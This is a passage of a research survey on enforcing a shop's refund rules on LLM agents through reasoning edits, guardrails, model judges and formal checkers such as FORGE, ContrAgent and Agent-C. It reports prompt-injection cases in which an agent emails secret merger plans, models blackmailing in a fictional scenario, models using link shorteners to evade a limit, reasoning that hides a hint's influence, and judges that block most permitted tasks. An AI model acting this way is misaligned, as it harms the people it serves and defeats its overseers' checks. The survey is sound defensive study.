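*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term prefill resistance for this tendency of a model's continuation to move back towards its usual behaviour after inserted text. Resistance does not require the model to notice the edit. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, altered the reasoning of four open models and asked the models whether anyone had changed it. Accuracy was generally only modestly above chance, even when half of the reasoning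 was deleted, and it was at chance when the models were not warned of possible changes.

Bhat and colleagues model errors and corrections as a process in which each step is either compliant or faulty. If δ is the probability that a compliant run goes wrong at the next step, and r is the probability that a faulty run recovers, the long-run share of compliant steps is r / (r + δ). If δ is 0.10 and the model recovers unaided with probability 0.05, only 33% of steps comply. If a checker catches 90% of the faults without raising false alarms, and its edits succeed 80% of the time, r becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.725, and 88% of steps comply. If the model usually returns to its first idea, so that edits succeed only 20% of the time, the share is 65%. Better detection would help little in that case, because most edits would still fail.

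### Whether the text governs the answer

Editing the reasoning is useful only if the reasoning affects what the model does. Researchers call reasoning text faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on (*Measuring AI Reasoning*, 2026). Faithful text can still contain mistakes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for faithfulness. The reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer, include everything in the prompt that influenced the answer, and be necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer. If the third condition fails, software can correct every sentence of the reasoning without changing what the model does.

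The second condition often fails. When a prompt contains a misleading hint, models may adopt the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" had this effect. They took reasoning written with the hint, cut it off after each sentence in turn, and had the model finish it without the hint. The more of this reasoning the model was given, the more often it chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

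The text therefore did influence the answer, but it contained no single faulty sentence to correct. An angry customer could affect a refund agent in the same way, by making each sentence of the agent's reasoning slightly more accommodating without triggering any rule.

Sometimes the outcome is settled before the reasoning begins. Kortukov and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt in six tests of behaviour. Depending on the model and the test, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced more than one outcome. On the rest, the model did the same thing every time, and the researchers suggest that its reasoning in those cases may be a rationalisation. An edit could still change such an outcome, because it inserts words the model would not have chosen, but it would have to overcome the model's strong tendency towards that outcome.

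The source of the inserted text also matters. Macar and colleagues tried to stop models from blackmailing someone in a fictional scenario by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences with the same meanings had much larger effects when the model had generated them itself at that point, and in some cases they eliminated the blackmail. Handwritten text fits less well into its surroundings, and the models often ignored it or soon overrode it.

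Prepared sentences did work in the Thinking Intervention results, but they mostly restated an instruction at the very start, while Macar and colleagues intervened in the middle of a decision. For a refund agent, it seems sensible to state the rules at the start in fixed words and to use rollback for later errors, so that the model corrects them in its own words.

### When the provider hides the reasoning

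Most users of hosted models cannot edit the reasoning. Napa and colleagues had to leave out the leading closed models because those models' interfaces do not accept prefilled reasoning. The Thinking Intervention paper warns that letting users edit the reasoning could help attackers get around a model's safeguards, so providers have a reason not to allow it.

Developers can still ask an agent to write a short visible thought before each action, and edit that thought. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to rewrite these thoughts, after which the agent chooses its action again based on the new thought. Their test includes authorised tasks that look risky and matching unauthorised tasks that look routine. GPT-5.5 on its own blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks. With rewriting, it completed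 57.8% and blocked just as many unauthorised actions. Across ten combinations of models and agent software, completion of authorised tasks rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points and blocking of unauthorised actions by 5.4.

These are the best results for text editing on closed models, and they show that visible thoughts can affect actions even if some reasoning stays hidden. But the edits can also make a model less safe. When the same model rewrote the thoughts without special training, GPT-5.5 completed 46.7% of the authorised tasks but blocked only 87.6% of the unauthorised actions. Even with the trained version, GPT-5.5's safety score across all four types of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. A language model simulated the tools, so the effect on a live system could differ.

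### Editing under the refund rules

For the refund procedure, the software should take its triggers from the trace rather than the agent's own claims wherever possible. A rule that checks only the reasoning would also miss any step the agent skips without mentioning it. In their comparison of methods, Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia say their own system covers omitted steps only partially.

| Rule | Possible edit | What can still go wrong |
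|---|---|---|
| R1 | If the agent plans to open an order before a successful check, roll back to the start of the plan | The agent calls `open_order` without writing a plan |
| R2 | Before a refund, insert "I need to find the customer's exact words of agreement" | The agent quotes an ambiguous reply and treats it as a yes |
| R3 | Replace any other destination with the original payment method | The agent names the new card in the call anyway |
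| R4 | When the order opens, insert its refund history from the shop's records | The agent overlooks or misreads the history |
| R5 | After a refund, insert "I still have to send the written notice" | The agent says goodbye and closes the session |

Every failure in the last column can happen because the model generates the tool call after the edit, and the edit only makes the right call more likely. As with steering, R5 benefits most, because the sentence can be inserted right after the refund, when it is needed. For R1, refusing the call is again more reliable, though a rollback may save the agent a failed attempt.

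The software should insert only sentences about what remains to be done, not claims that a step is complete. If it wrote "The customer has agreed to the terms" to keep the agent moving before the customer had agreed, the agent would continue from a false statement. The shop should also log every edit separately. Otherwise, someone reviewing a disputed refund may read "I need to verify the customer first" and think the agent wrote it.

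## Checking actions at the boundaries of the workflow

A workflow guardrail is software outside the model that checks the model's input and output. It can block a tool call, such as a refund, regardless of the reasoning that led to it, whereas editing the reasoning text still leaves the tool call to the model. A guardrail needs only the input and output text, so it works with any hosted model.

### Where a check can stand

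In the refund agent's workflow, software can check five things:

| What it checks | When | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Before the model reads the customer's message | Turn away a request for help with card fraud |
| Retrieved material | Before the model reads a document or tool result | Remove an order note claiming that the customer is already verified |
| Tool call | Before the tool runs | Refuse a refund to a new card |
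| Output | Before the customer reads the reply | Hold back a reply that misstates the refund terms |
| Sequence of steps | Before each call and when the session closes | Refuse to open an order until the trace shows a successful identity check |

Many guardrails filter only inputs and outputs. Ramnauth and colleagues describe two, OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard, which sort messages into categories such as hate speech and self-harm. A refund to the wrong card does not fit either of these categories. Other frameworks let developers write their own checks, but according to the same paper, they typically apply them to single inputs and outputs. R1, however, depends on what happened earlier in the session.

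Output checks have a timing problem when the reply streams, meaning that the customer sees the words as the model produces them. If the model writes 50 tokens per second, checking a 300-token reply whole delays it by six seconds. Checking 50 tokens at a time cuts the delay to one second, but the first piece may promise a full refund while the condition that makes the promise true comes in the next. If the model then omits the condition, the customer has already read a false promise. Guardrails AI, a library that Ramnauth and colleagues mention, has functions that repair output as it streams, but they can't retract words already on the screen. The shop can avoid the problem for R2 by having its own software send the refund terms as fixed text.

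### Responding to a violation

When software finds a violation, it can block the action, ask a person, return the problem to the model for another try, or perform a missing step itself. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for choosing between these responses. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response to enforce. In the paper's example, the software asks the user to confirm before an agent transfers money to anyone who is not a verified family member.

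A rule can also respond to the end of a task, which suits R5:

```
rule @notice_before_closing
trigger agent_finish
check
    refund_paid
    !notice_sent
enforce
    invoke_action(send_notice)
end
```

The shop would write `refund_paid` and `notice_sent` as short functions that read the trace. These functions must match each notice to its refund. When the agent marks its task complete, the software sends any missing notice.

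Asking a person to approve actions works only if they get few enough requests to read each one properly. When Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent risky instructions, their rules held back 333 programs for inspection. The researchers judged 58 of these (17%) harmless and let them run. Every instruction was meant to be risky, so the share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary use. Staff who see many false alarms may start approving requests by habit.

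### Guiding the conversation with flows

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, handles rules about what the agent should say. It sits between the user and the model and manages the dialogue (*NeMo Guardrails*, 2023). Developers describe the conversation as flows, which NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* defines as sequences of user and bot messages. In a flow for R2, the user would request a refund, and the bot would state the terms and then ask for agreement.

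The software first identifies the type of message the customer has sent. According to *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), it then finds the most similar flows and gives them to a language model as examples, and the model produces the next step. This lets the agent handle messages that no developer foresaw. It also means that a complaint such as "This kettle is useless, sort it out" may not start the refund flow, in which case the customer may never hear the terms. Flows of this kind only influence the path of the dialogue when a model chooses the next step from examples, although NVIDIA's *Dialog Rails* describes them as enforcing it. The shop therefore still needs a check on the refund call.

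### Judging meaning with a second model

When code cannot evaluate a rule, a second model can check it by reading the conversation. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained a family of such judges. The developer writes the rules in plain language, for example "Do not issue a refund unless the customer has clearly agreed to the stated terms." The judge returns a pass or fail and can explain any violation.

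The largest version of the judge, with eight billion parameters, had an F1 score of 73.1 out of 100 on the researchers' own test of 543 dialogues. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. GPT-4o mini scored 70.1 and Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1. With its reasoning switched off, the judge still scored 72.5.

DynaGuard's explanations can help a model correct itself. Hoover and colleagues tested Ministral-8B on prompts containing instructions that code can check. When DynaGuard found a violation, it explained the problem and Ministral tried again. This raised Ministral's accuracy from 57.3% to 63.8%, while three other guard models brought no improvement.

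However, DynaGuard's verdicts don't always depend on the rules it is given. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) found that reordering the rules lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. They then took conversations that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, which should have changed every verdict to "safe". Only 36% of DynaGuard's verdicts changed, compared with 82% for a general four-billion-parameter model that reasoned first. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing guard, but a shop can easily repeat the test by deleting R2 and checking whether the judge still reports a violation.

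Retries increase the chance that a judge lets a violation through. Suppose a judge misses 10% of violations and the model keeps rewriting a bad reply without fixing it. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five bad versions gets through is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

### Checking a call against the history

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use code for the decision itself. Their system, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results, and checks each proposed action against rules in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. R1 could look like this:

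```
Deny(a) :- ToolCall(a, "open_order"), not IdentityVerified().
```

The software blocks action `a` if every condition to the right of `:-` is true. FORGE's retail policy for τ²-bench has a broader version that blocks almost every tool until the customer has logged in, and then blocks calls that name a different customer. The policy also restricts refunds to the original payment method or a gift card in the customer's profile, and locks an order after a return or cancellation. These rules are similar to R3 and R4.

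Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so the effect of a missing record depends on the rule. If FORGE misses a successful identity check, R1 keeps the order closed, which is inconvenient but safe. If it misses an earlier refund, a rule that denies repeat refunds will allow a second one.

R2 needs similar care. FORGE's airline policy accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the earlier conversation, without tying it to a particular reservation. Under this rule, a yes to the first refund in the refund procedure would also cover the second, which is the drift R2 should prevent. The retail policy is stricter and carries over an earlier confirmation only if the agent's proposal matched the action and the order.

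FORGE also records which earlier events may have influenced an action. In one test, a document contained instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. GPT-4.1 mini sent them in all five runs, although its prompt prohibited leaking data. FORGE then blocked outside emails whenever the agent had read both untrusted and secret material, and no such emails were sent in five runs.

On τ²-bench, Palumbo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro four times on each airline and retail task, with and without FORGE. They compared success rates separately for the combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked something:

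| Domain | FORGE blocked an action | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Yes | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Airline | No | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Retail | Yes | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Retail | No | 89.5% | 88.8% |

Blocking therefore improved results, probably because it stopped mistakes that would have left the database in the wrong state and gave the agent another chance. Each decision typically took less than a millisecond. These scores don't reflect every violation. In 17 of the retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up products before logging the customer in, and 13 of those runs received full marks.

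FORGE's rules can require that something has already happened, but they have no operator for requiring that something happen later. In a test with a coding agent, the researchers partly work around this with a rule that blocks further edits once more than 1,000 lines have gone without a security scan. A shop could block all other calls after a refund until the agent sends the notice. The agent could still end the session without sending it, so the shop would also need a check when the session ends.

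### What commercial platforms offer

In 2024, *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* listed guardrail products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a newer product, which lets customers deploy NeMo Guardrails as a service on Red Hat OpenShift AI, a platform for running AI models. The service can check inputs and outputs for sensitive data or unwanted content, or against customers' own validation rules. Customers can also connect it to a gateway that carries agents' tool calls. They define each check once, and the gateway applies it.

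Developers can add some checks without changing the agent. In *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, Etikala (2026) uses a proxy that inspects the agent's requests. The checks are meant to stop a banking assistant from explaining check fraud, answering profanity or helping with a chocolate cake. Software can detect each of these failures from a single message. To enforce R1, a gateway would also need the results of earlier calls in the same session.

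### ContrAgent's contracts

ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues that reminds agents of missing notices, combines checks on the history with rules about later steps. Two of its three authors list an affiliation with Sponsio Labs, and its code was developed from that company's open-source software for enforcing rules on agents, so those two may have a commercial interest in the results.

Each rule is a contract that pairs an assumption about what the agent's surroundings must provide with a guarantee about what the agent must do in return. In one of the paper's examples, a policy service must supply valid authorization data, and the agent must then keep refunds within the authorized limit. If the service supplies bad data, the system attributes the failure to the service, not the agent. This helps with diagnosis, but an assumption that is too broad could excuse real violations.

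The system prepares and checks contracts in four steps:

1. A language model translates each requirement into a temporal formula with blanks for the basic statements.
2. A program fills the blanks from a fixed list of tests, such as whether the agent called a tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls it has made.
3. Each contract yields two automata, one for the assumption and one for the guarantee. A person reviews the formulas.
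4. At each event, the software evaluates the tests and updates both automata.

Counters stay outside the automata, so a limit on the number or size of refunds doesn't add states. In practice, the software keeps the part of each formula that the run still has to satisfy and simplifies it after every event, instead of building the full automata. For R1, this part becomes "true" once the identity check succeeds and "false" if the agent opens the order first. According to the paper, with some formulas the software may report a violation only after it has become unavoidable.

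When used online, ContrAgent checks a tool call before it runs. It can block the call, redirect it to a safer one or pass it to a person, and it reports the missing step to the model. It can also withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption, although this doesn't undo what the tool did. The same contracts can be used offline to grade recorded runs.

R5 can take two forms. If the notice only has to come eventually, the contract stays open until the session closes. If it must be the agent's next action, the software sends the agent this requirement after the refund and rejects any other action. The stricter form catches the omission earlier, but it would also reject a harmless lookup of the customer's email address.

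### ContrAgent on four benchmarks

SOPBench, the test of standard operating procedures, provided the only live trial. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains. The procedure permitted some requests and prohibited others:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Prohibited tasks blocked | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | 1.96 s |
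| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | +0.91 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | +1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | +0.14 s |

The second model blocked about as many prohibited tasks as ContrAgent did, but it also stopped most of the permitted ones. With a weaker version of Gemini, the proportion of prohibited tasks blocked fell to 45% when the procedure was in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. ContrAgent could not make the weaker model more capable, and the proportion of tasks completed fell from 90% to 68%.

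This is strong evidence for using code rather than a model judge when the procedure is already precise. SOPBench supplies its conditions in a structured form, but a shop would have to write them first. Xiao and colleagues also ran the same contracts on recorded runs from 23 models. For 19 of the models, the contracts wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs. But they caught about 75% of the unsafe runs overall, and 54.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the 98% in the live trial.

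AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in tool results. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs and counted an attack as stopped if ContrAgent would have blocked it. The comparison below is for GPT-4o, and the figures for the other defences come from published results:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Added time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | None |
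| ContrAgent | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
| Classifier that detects injected text | 7.95% | 41.9% | About 50 ms |
| Model that selects the allowed tools | 6.84% | 71.8% | About 500 ms |

Selecting tools with a model stopped more attacks than ContrAgent did, and the agent completed at least as many tasks. ContrAgent was faster, but a half-second delay is worth accepting to stop a fraudulent payment. ContrAgent also used each task's reference solution to decide which recipients were legitimate, which a real shop would not have. A version with contracts learned from the attacks let through only 0.79% of them, but the researchers tested it on those same attacks.

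The third benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a system can identify unsafe behaviour in records of agent activity. ContrAgent achieved an average F1 score of 91.8 over 571 records, compared with 74.4 for GPT-4o and about 89 for people. AgentAuditor, which uses a Gemini judge and a store of past cases, scored higher than ContrAgent. ContrAgent missed 13% of the unsafe records, typically because the danger depended on the meaning of the text.

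The researchers graded 4,464 recorded runs on τ²-bench for both result and procedure. Claude 3.7 reached the right result on all four attempts in 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but no task had four attempts that were all both correct and free of violations. Almost all of this drop came from one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule was excluded, 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains passed both tests on all four attempts. A count of violations is therefore hard to interpret unless it separates minor rules from serious ones.

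Across the four benchmarks, the median check took between 0.04 and 0.59 milliseconds. Almost any shop could afford to check every call.

### R1 to R5 at the boundary

For the refund procedure, the checks could work like this:

| Rule | Check | Response | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Before any tool reveals an order, look for a successful identity check | Block the call and ask for the check | A genuine customer cannot answer the questions |
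| R2 | Before a refund, look for the customer's recorded acceptance of the terms for that order | Block the refund and send the terms | The customer accepts without reading |
| R3 | Before a refund, compare the destination with the shop's records | Block the refund or pass the case to a person | The original card has expired |
| R4 | Before a refund, read the order's refund history, including payments in progress | Block the refund | The agent proposes two refunds at once, and both pass before either is recorded |
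| R5 | When the session closes, match every refund to a notice | Send the missing notice | The message fails to arrive |

Blocking is enough for R1, R3 and R4 if the software checks refunds one at a time. Under R2, a block stops a premature refund but doesn't make the model state the terms. The model might ask "Shall I go ahead?" and try again after a yes, so the software should send the terms itself and accept only a recorded answer to them. R5 also requires the software to act, because blocking a call can't produce a notice.

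### Wrong blocks and repeated attempts

A guard that blocks too much can do more harm than the violations it prevents. In FORGE's test on AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks when the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding FORGE's rules about where information came from reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also reduced task completion to 62.5%. Under a stricter policy, which blocked any consequential call once the agent had read untrusted text, task completion was only 33.2%. Agents often need outside text to do their jobs, so blocking calls based only on the source of a text works poorly compared with a precise rule.

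A shop can find many mistaken blocks before they affect anyone by testing the rules on recorded sessions, or on live ones without enforcing them, and reading every session in which the guard would have blocked an action. The test won't show how the agent would have responded to a block.

Agents often recover from a blocked action when the message names the missing step. Among FORGE's τ²-bench runs with a blocked action, 77% of the airline runs and 82% of the retail runs still succeeded. In another test, agents had to register before using a drug database. Over 15 runs, five for each of three medical questions, FORGE blocked 40 attempts to skip registration. The agents then registered, and every run ended with the correct answer. The average run took 67 seconds instead of 59.

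An agent may not recover after a call is blocked. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, ContrAgent explained why it had blocked a call and allowed a retry, but the agent sometimes gave up. An agent can also get stuck retrying. FORGE's message in the drug-database test told agents to repeat the registration call until they got approval, which could continue forever if approval never came. The same could happen to a refund agent whose customer has forgotten the postcode on the account. The software should count failed attempts and pass the case to a person after, say, three.

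A blocked agent may also look for a workaround, like the Claude models that used link shorteners to evade a limit. The message should therefore include a permitted alternative, and the shop should treat a series of different blocked calls as a reason for review.

### Actions and messages that escape the check

FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and requests from two common web libraries, but code that opens its own network connection can bypass it. Even a perfect rule on `issue_refund` would provide very little protection if the refund agent could run code or write directly to the shop's database.

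FORGE can make the other routes useless by keeping a password or access key on the server and adding it to a web request only after approving the request. An agent that never holds the key to the payment service can't pay a refund without the check. The shop can also put R3 and R4 inside the payment service, where they apply to every caller, including staff.

Messages are harder to control because their words alone can cause harm. Air Canada was held liable for what its chatbot told a customer. A refund agent could also give out another customer's address or say that a payment has gone through when it has not. In ContrAgent's AgentDojo test, 82% of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others achieved their aim in its written answer.

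Code can check some claims in messages. If a model replies that the shop has paid a refund, the software can look for the payment in the trace. Other claims need a model judge. In one FORGE demonstration, a personal assistant holds a man's private messages, and another agent asks when he is free. The first draft reveals medical appointments and stress at work. A model judge rejects the draft, and the assistant rewrites it without seeing the private messages again, so it can remove details but has no source for new ones. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can still miss a cleverly worded leak.

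### Letting code choose the next step

A fixed workflow avoids many of these problems by never letting the model choose the action. Code runs the steps in order, and the model only interprets the customer's messages and writes replies. For a refund, the code would:

1. Ask the model to collect the customer's details, then run the identity check. After three failures, pass the case to a person.
2. Open the order and read its refund history. If there has already been a refund, stop.
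3. Display the terms and wait for the customer to accept them.
4. Pay the original payment method, record the payment and send the notice.

The model cannot skip or reorder steps because the code controls the sequence. If the model writes "I have verified your identity" too early, the code still waits for the check. CXBench used the same approach for a single step, with its software submitting the agent's draft after the customer had confirmed it. The model can still get the content of a step wrong, for instance by picking the wrong item from the customer's order.

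A fixed workflow is less flexible. A customer may ask about an exchange after reading the terms, mention a second order or decide to keep the item. Developers have to plan for each possibility or send the customer to a person. If six kinds of interruption can occur at any of the four steps, developers have at least 24 cases to design. No experiment described here compares a fixed workflow with a monitored agent on the same tasks, so it is unclear how many customers this would affect.

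A shop doesn't have to script the whole conversation. The agent can talk freely, for example to answer questions about delivery, but it gets a `start_refund` tool instead of `issue_refund`. Calling `start_refund` hands the session to the four steps above, and the agent takes over again when they finish or the customer changes the subject. If the agent calls it at the wrong moment, the customer sees an unnecessary identity check or page of terms, but no money moves.

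## Enforcing the order of tool calls while they are being generated

A token mask can prevent a malformed refund call but not a premature one, because only the trace shows which steps have happened. A workflow guardrail can check the trace, but when it refuses a call, the model has to start again. Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which combines token-level control with a check on the whole trace. If a call breaks a rule, Agent-C erases it and has the model write another from that point.

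### Rules about calls and their contents

Agent-C's rule language has five basic forms. P and Q are tools, and a and b are conditions on the calls:

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before(P, a, Q, b) | If the agent calls P and a is true, it must have called Q earlier with b true |
| After(P, a, Q, b) | If the agent calls P and a is true, it must call Q later with b true |
| Seq(P, a, Q, b) | The session must contain a call to P with a true, and later a call to Q with b true |
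| Forall(P, a) | Every call to P must meet a |
| Exists(P, a) | At least one call to P must meet a |

Developers can combine these with "and", "or" and "not". Before suits R1 because it allows sessions in which the agent never opens an order, which Seq would reject.

Conditions can compare the arguments of two calls, use the result of an earlier call (`output`) or query the shop's records (`state`). In simplified form, the refund rules might be:

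| Rule | Agent-C version |
|---|---|
| R1 | `Before(open_order(), True, v: verify_identity(), output(v) == "success")` |
| R2 | `Before(issue_refund(order=o1), True, action_confirmed(order=o2), o1 == o2)` |
| R3 | `Before(issue_refund(order=o1, to=m), True, open_order(order=o2), o1 == o2 && state(original_method(o1, m)) == true)` |
| R4 | `not Seq(issue_refund(order=o1), True, issue_refund(order=o2), o1 == o2)` |
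| R5 | `After(issue_refund(order=o1), True, send_notice(order=o2), o1 == o2)` |

These rules have variables for the order number, so a session can involve two orders without a separate copy of each rule. R4 still covers only one session, and would need a further query to the order's refund history to account for earlier ones. The language has no "next" operator, so it cannot require the notice to be the agent's next call.

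### The question put to the solver

Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which can make statements about all positions in a trace (∀) or about at least one (∃). Before and After become:

Before: ∀t [callₜ = P ∧ a → ∃t′ < t (callₜ′ = Q ∧ b)]

After: ∀t [callₜ = P ∧ a → ∃t′ > t (callₜ′ = Q ∧ b)]

The software also records the trace so far as a list of facts, adds the proposed call at the next position, and uses a solver called Z3 to check whether any finite continuation could satisfy all the rules. If one could, the call can go ahead. Requiring every continuation to satisfy the rules would be too strict, since the agent could always break a rule later. In terms of the four verdicts used earlier, Agent-C rejects a call only if it would make a violation permanent.

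The solver checks all the rules together, so it can also detect conflicts such as the earlier one between R5 and a customer's request for no further messages. If the shop logs that request as a tool call, Agent-C would reject any later refund.

### A refund before verification

With an open model, Agent-C generates a call as follows:

1. The model writes the tool's name. If it writes ordinary text instead, the software checks whether the session could end at that point without breaking a rule.
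2. The model writes the arguments one at a time. If a value has the wrong type, the software backtracks to the start of that argument and the model writes it again.
3. When the call is complete, the software makes any necessary database queries and runs the solver.
4. If the solver finds a valid continuation, the tool runs. Otherwise the software backtracks to the tool's name and tries again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation.
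5. After a set number of failed attempts, the software adds an error message to the conversation, which the model can read on its next turn.

Suppose a customer writes "Refund order 4812, please" and the agent immediately tries to call `issue_refund`. R1 covers only opening an order, so the shop needs a second Before rule that requires a successful identity check before `issue_refund`.

The trace is empty when the model writes `issue_refund` and puts "kettle" where the order number belongs. This is a type error, so the software erases only that argument, and the model writes 4812 instead. The solver then checks a trace with the refund at position 0. The new rule requires a successful identity check at an earlier position, and no later event can create one, so the solver finds no valid continuation. The software erases the call back to the tool's name.

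As an invented example, the model might start with `issue_refund` with probability 0.60, `verify_identity` with 0.30 and ordinary text with 0.10. If the penalty rules out the refund entirely, the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. In ordinary text, the model might ask for the customer's postcode, which would be the right next step. A call to `verify_identity` would also be allowed, even with an invented postcode, because no rule limits that argument. The identity check would then fail, and its result in the trace would keep the refund blocked. Once a check succeeds, a new refund call satisfies the verification rule, though R2 still requires the customer's agreement.

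Agent-C runs its solver only when a call is complete, so it decides at the same point as an ordinary guardrail. Its token-level control affects how the model recovers.

### Coarser retries for hosted models

With hosted models, Agent-C cannot access the full next-token distribution or backtrack within a reply, so it lets the model finish before checking the types and the rules. If the call fails either check, Agent-C discards the whole reply and sends the full prompt again.

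Sending the same prompt again may not help much, because Kamath and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature zero, where a model usually gives the same reply to the same prompt. Recovery then probably depends on the error message that follows the failed attempts. One of their examples, with the open model Qwen3-8B, also fits this explanation. A customer wanted to exchange two tea kettles, and the agent tried to read the order before identifying the customer. Agent-C rejected the call. In the next round, the agent reasoned about the problem, looked up the customer by name and postcode, and completed the exchange.

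### What the theorems guarantee

The paper's soundness theorem shows that if the trace complies with the rules and the algorithm returns a tool call, the trace still complies after that call is added, meaning that some valid continuation exists. A second theorem shows that every run that ends in the state called "safe" has satisfied all the rules.

A run can also end in an error state. For example, an agent might pay a refund and say goodbye without sending the notice. The solver allows the refund because a notice could still follow. When the agent tries to finish, the solver detects that R5 is unmet and the run ends in error. The theorem still holds because it does not cover such runs, but the customer gets no notice unless the shop's own software sends one.

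In the formal model, any reply without a tool call also ends the run, although a customer-service session has many such replies. Taken literally, this rule would prevent the agent from writing to the customer between the refund and the notice.

Both theorems assume that the rules express the policy correctly and that the database queries return the right answers. They also assume that no other process changes the records during the run, so the guarantee does not cover two sessions refunding the same order at once. If the solver does not finish within its two-minute limit, Agent-C rejects the call. This prevents a possible violation but could block a legitimate refund.

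For R2, Agent-C has the same weakness as the `record_consent` tool considered earlier. The agent itself records the customer's approval by calling `action_confirmed`, so the proof covers only the order of the two calls, not whether the customer said yes.

### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C three times on each of τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. They compared it with unrestricted agents and, for the open Qwen3 models, with DynaGuard's model judge and AgentSpec's rules. Task success here means that the agent completed the task without breaking a rule:

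| Model and method | Retail: conformance | Retail: task success | Airline: conformance | Airline: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, unrestricted | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unrestricted | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
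| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, unrestricted | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

Agent-C had the highest task success in every group except Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, where AgentSpec did slightly better. For the two closed models, the gains ranged from 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. The combined success rates in the abstract that Kamath and colleagues submitted to the ICLR conference match these results, rising from 66.1% to 69.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The higher figures in the full paper's abstract (71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5) do not match them.

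The researchers also wrote 17 tasks per domain in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a stranger's order. Unrestricted Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in five of the 17 retail tasks (29.4%). With Agent-C, no model carried out any of the harmful requests. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025, so newer models may attempt fewer forbidden actions for Agent-C to block.

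### How much the 100% tells us

Agent-C's perfect conformance score may show only that the program works as designed. Kamath and colleagues measured conformance by analysing each finished trace, but they do not state whether the scorer used the same rules that Agent-C enforced. If it did, the theorems already imply 100% conformance for every run that ended safely, and the score does not test whether those rules capture the policy.

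A test with generated rules supports this reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and Qwen3-8B scored the same with these rules as with the handwritten ones, at 100% conformance and 42.11% task success. Yet at least one generated rule is weaker as printed. Both versions require the agent to look up the customer before reading a profile, but only the handwritten one requires the profile to belong to that customer, so an agent could follow the generated rule and still read someone else's profile. Either the ordinary tasks never exposed this difference, or the scorer checked conformance against whichever rules were in force.

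The rules also cover only part of the policy. Agent-C's trace contains only tool calls, so its rules cannot express the ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this ban in nearly all its successful runs in the τ²-bench study by Xiao and colleagues. The retail policy's ban on making up information is more serious, and checking the order of tool calls cannot detect violations of it either.

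Some runs may also be missing from the results. A success rate of 42.11% in all three trials corresponds to 48 of 114 tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 115 gives that rate. Kamath and colleagues do not report how many runs ended in error or how they counted those runs. If they excluded them, conformance would look better than it was.

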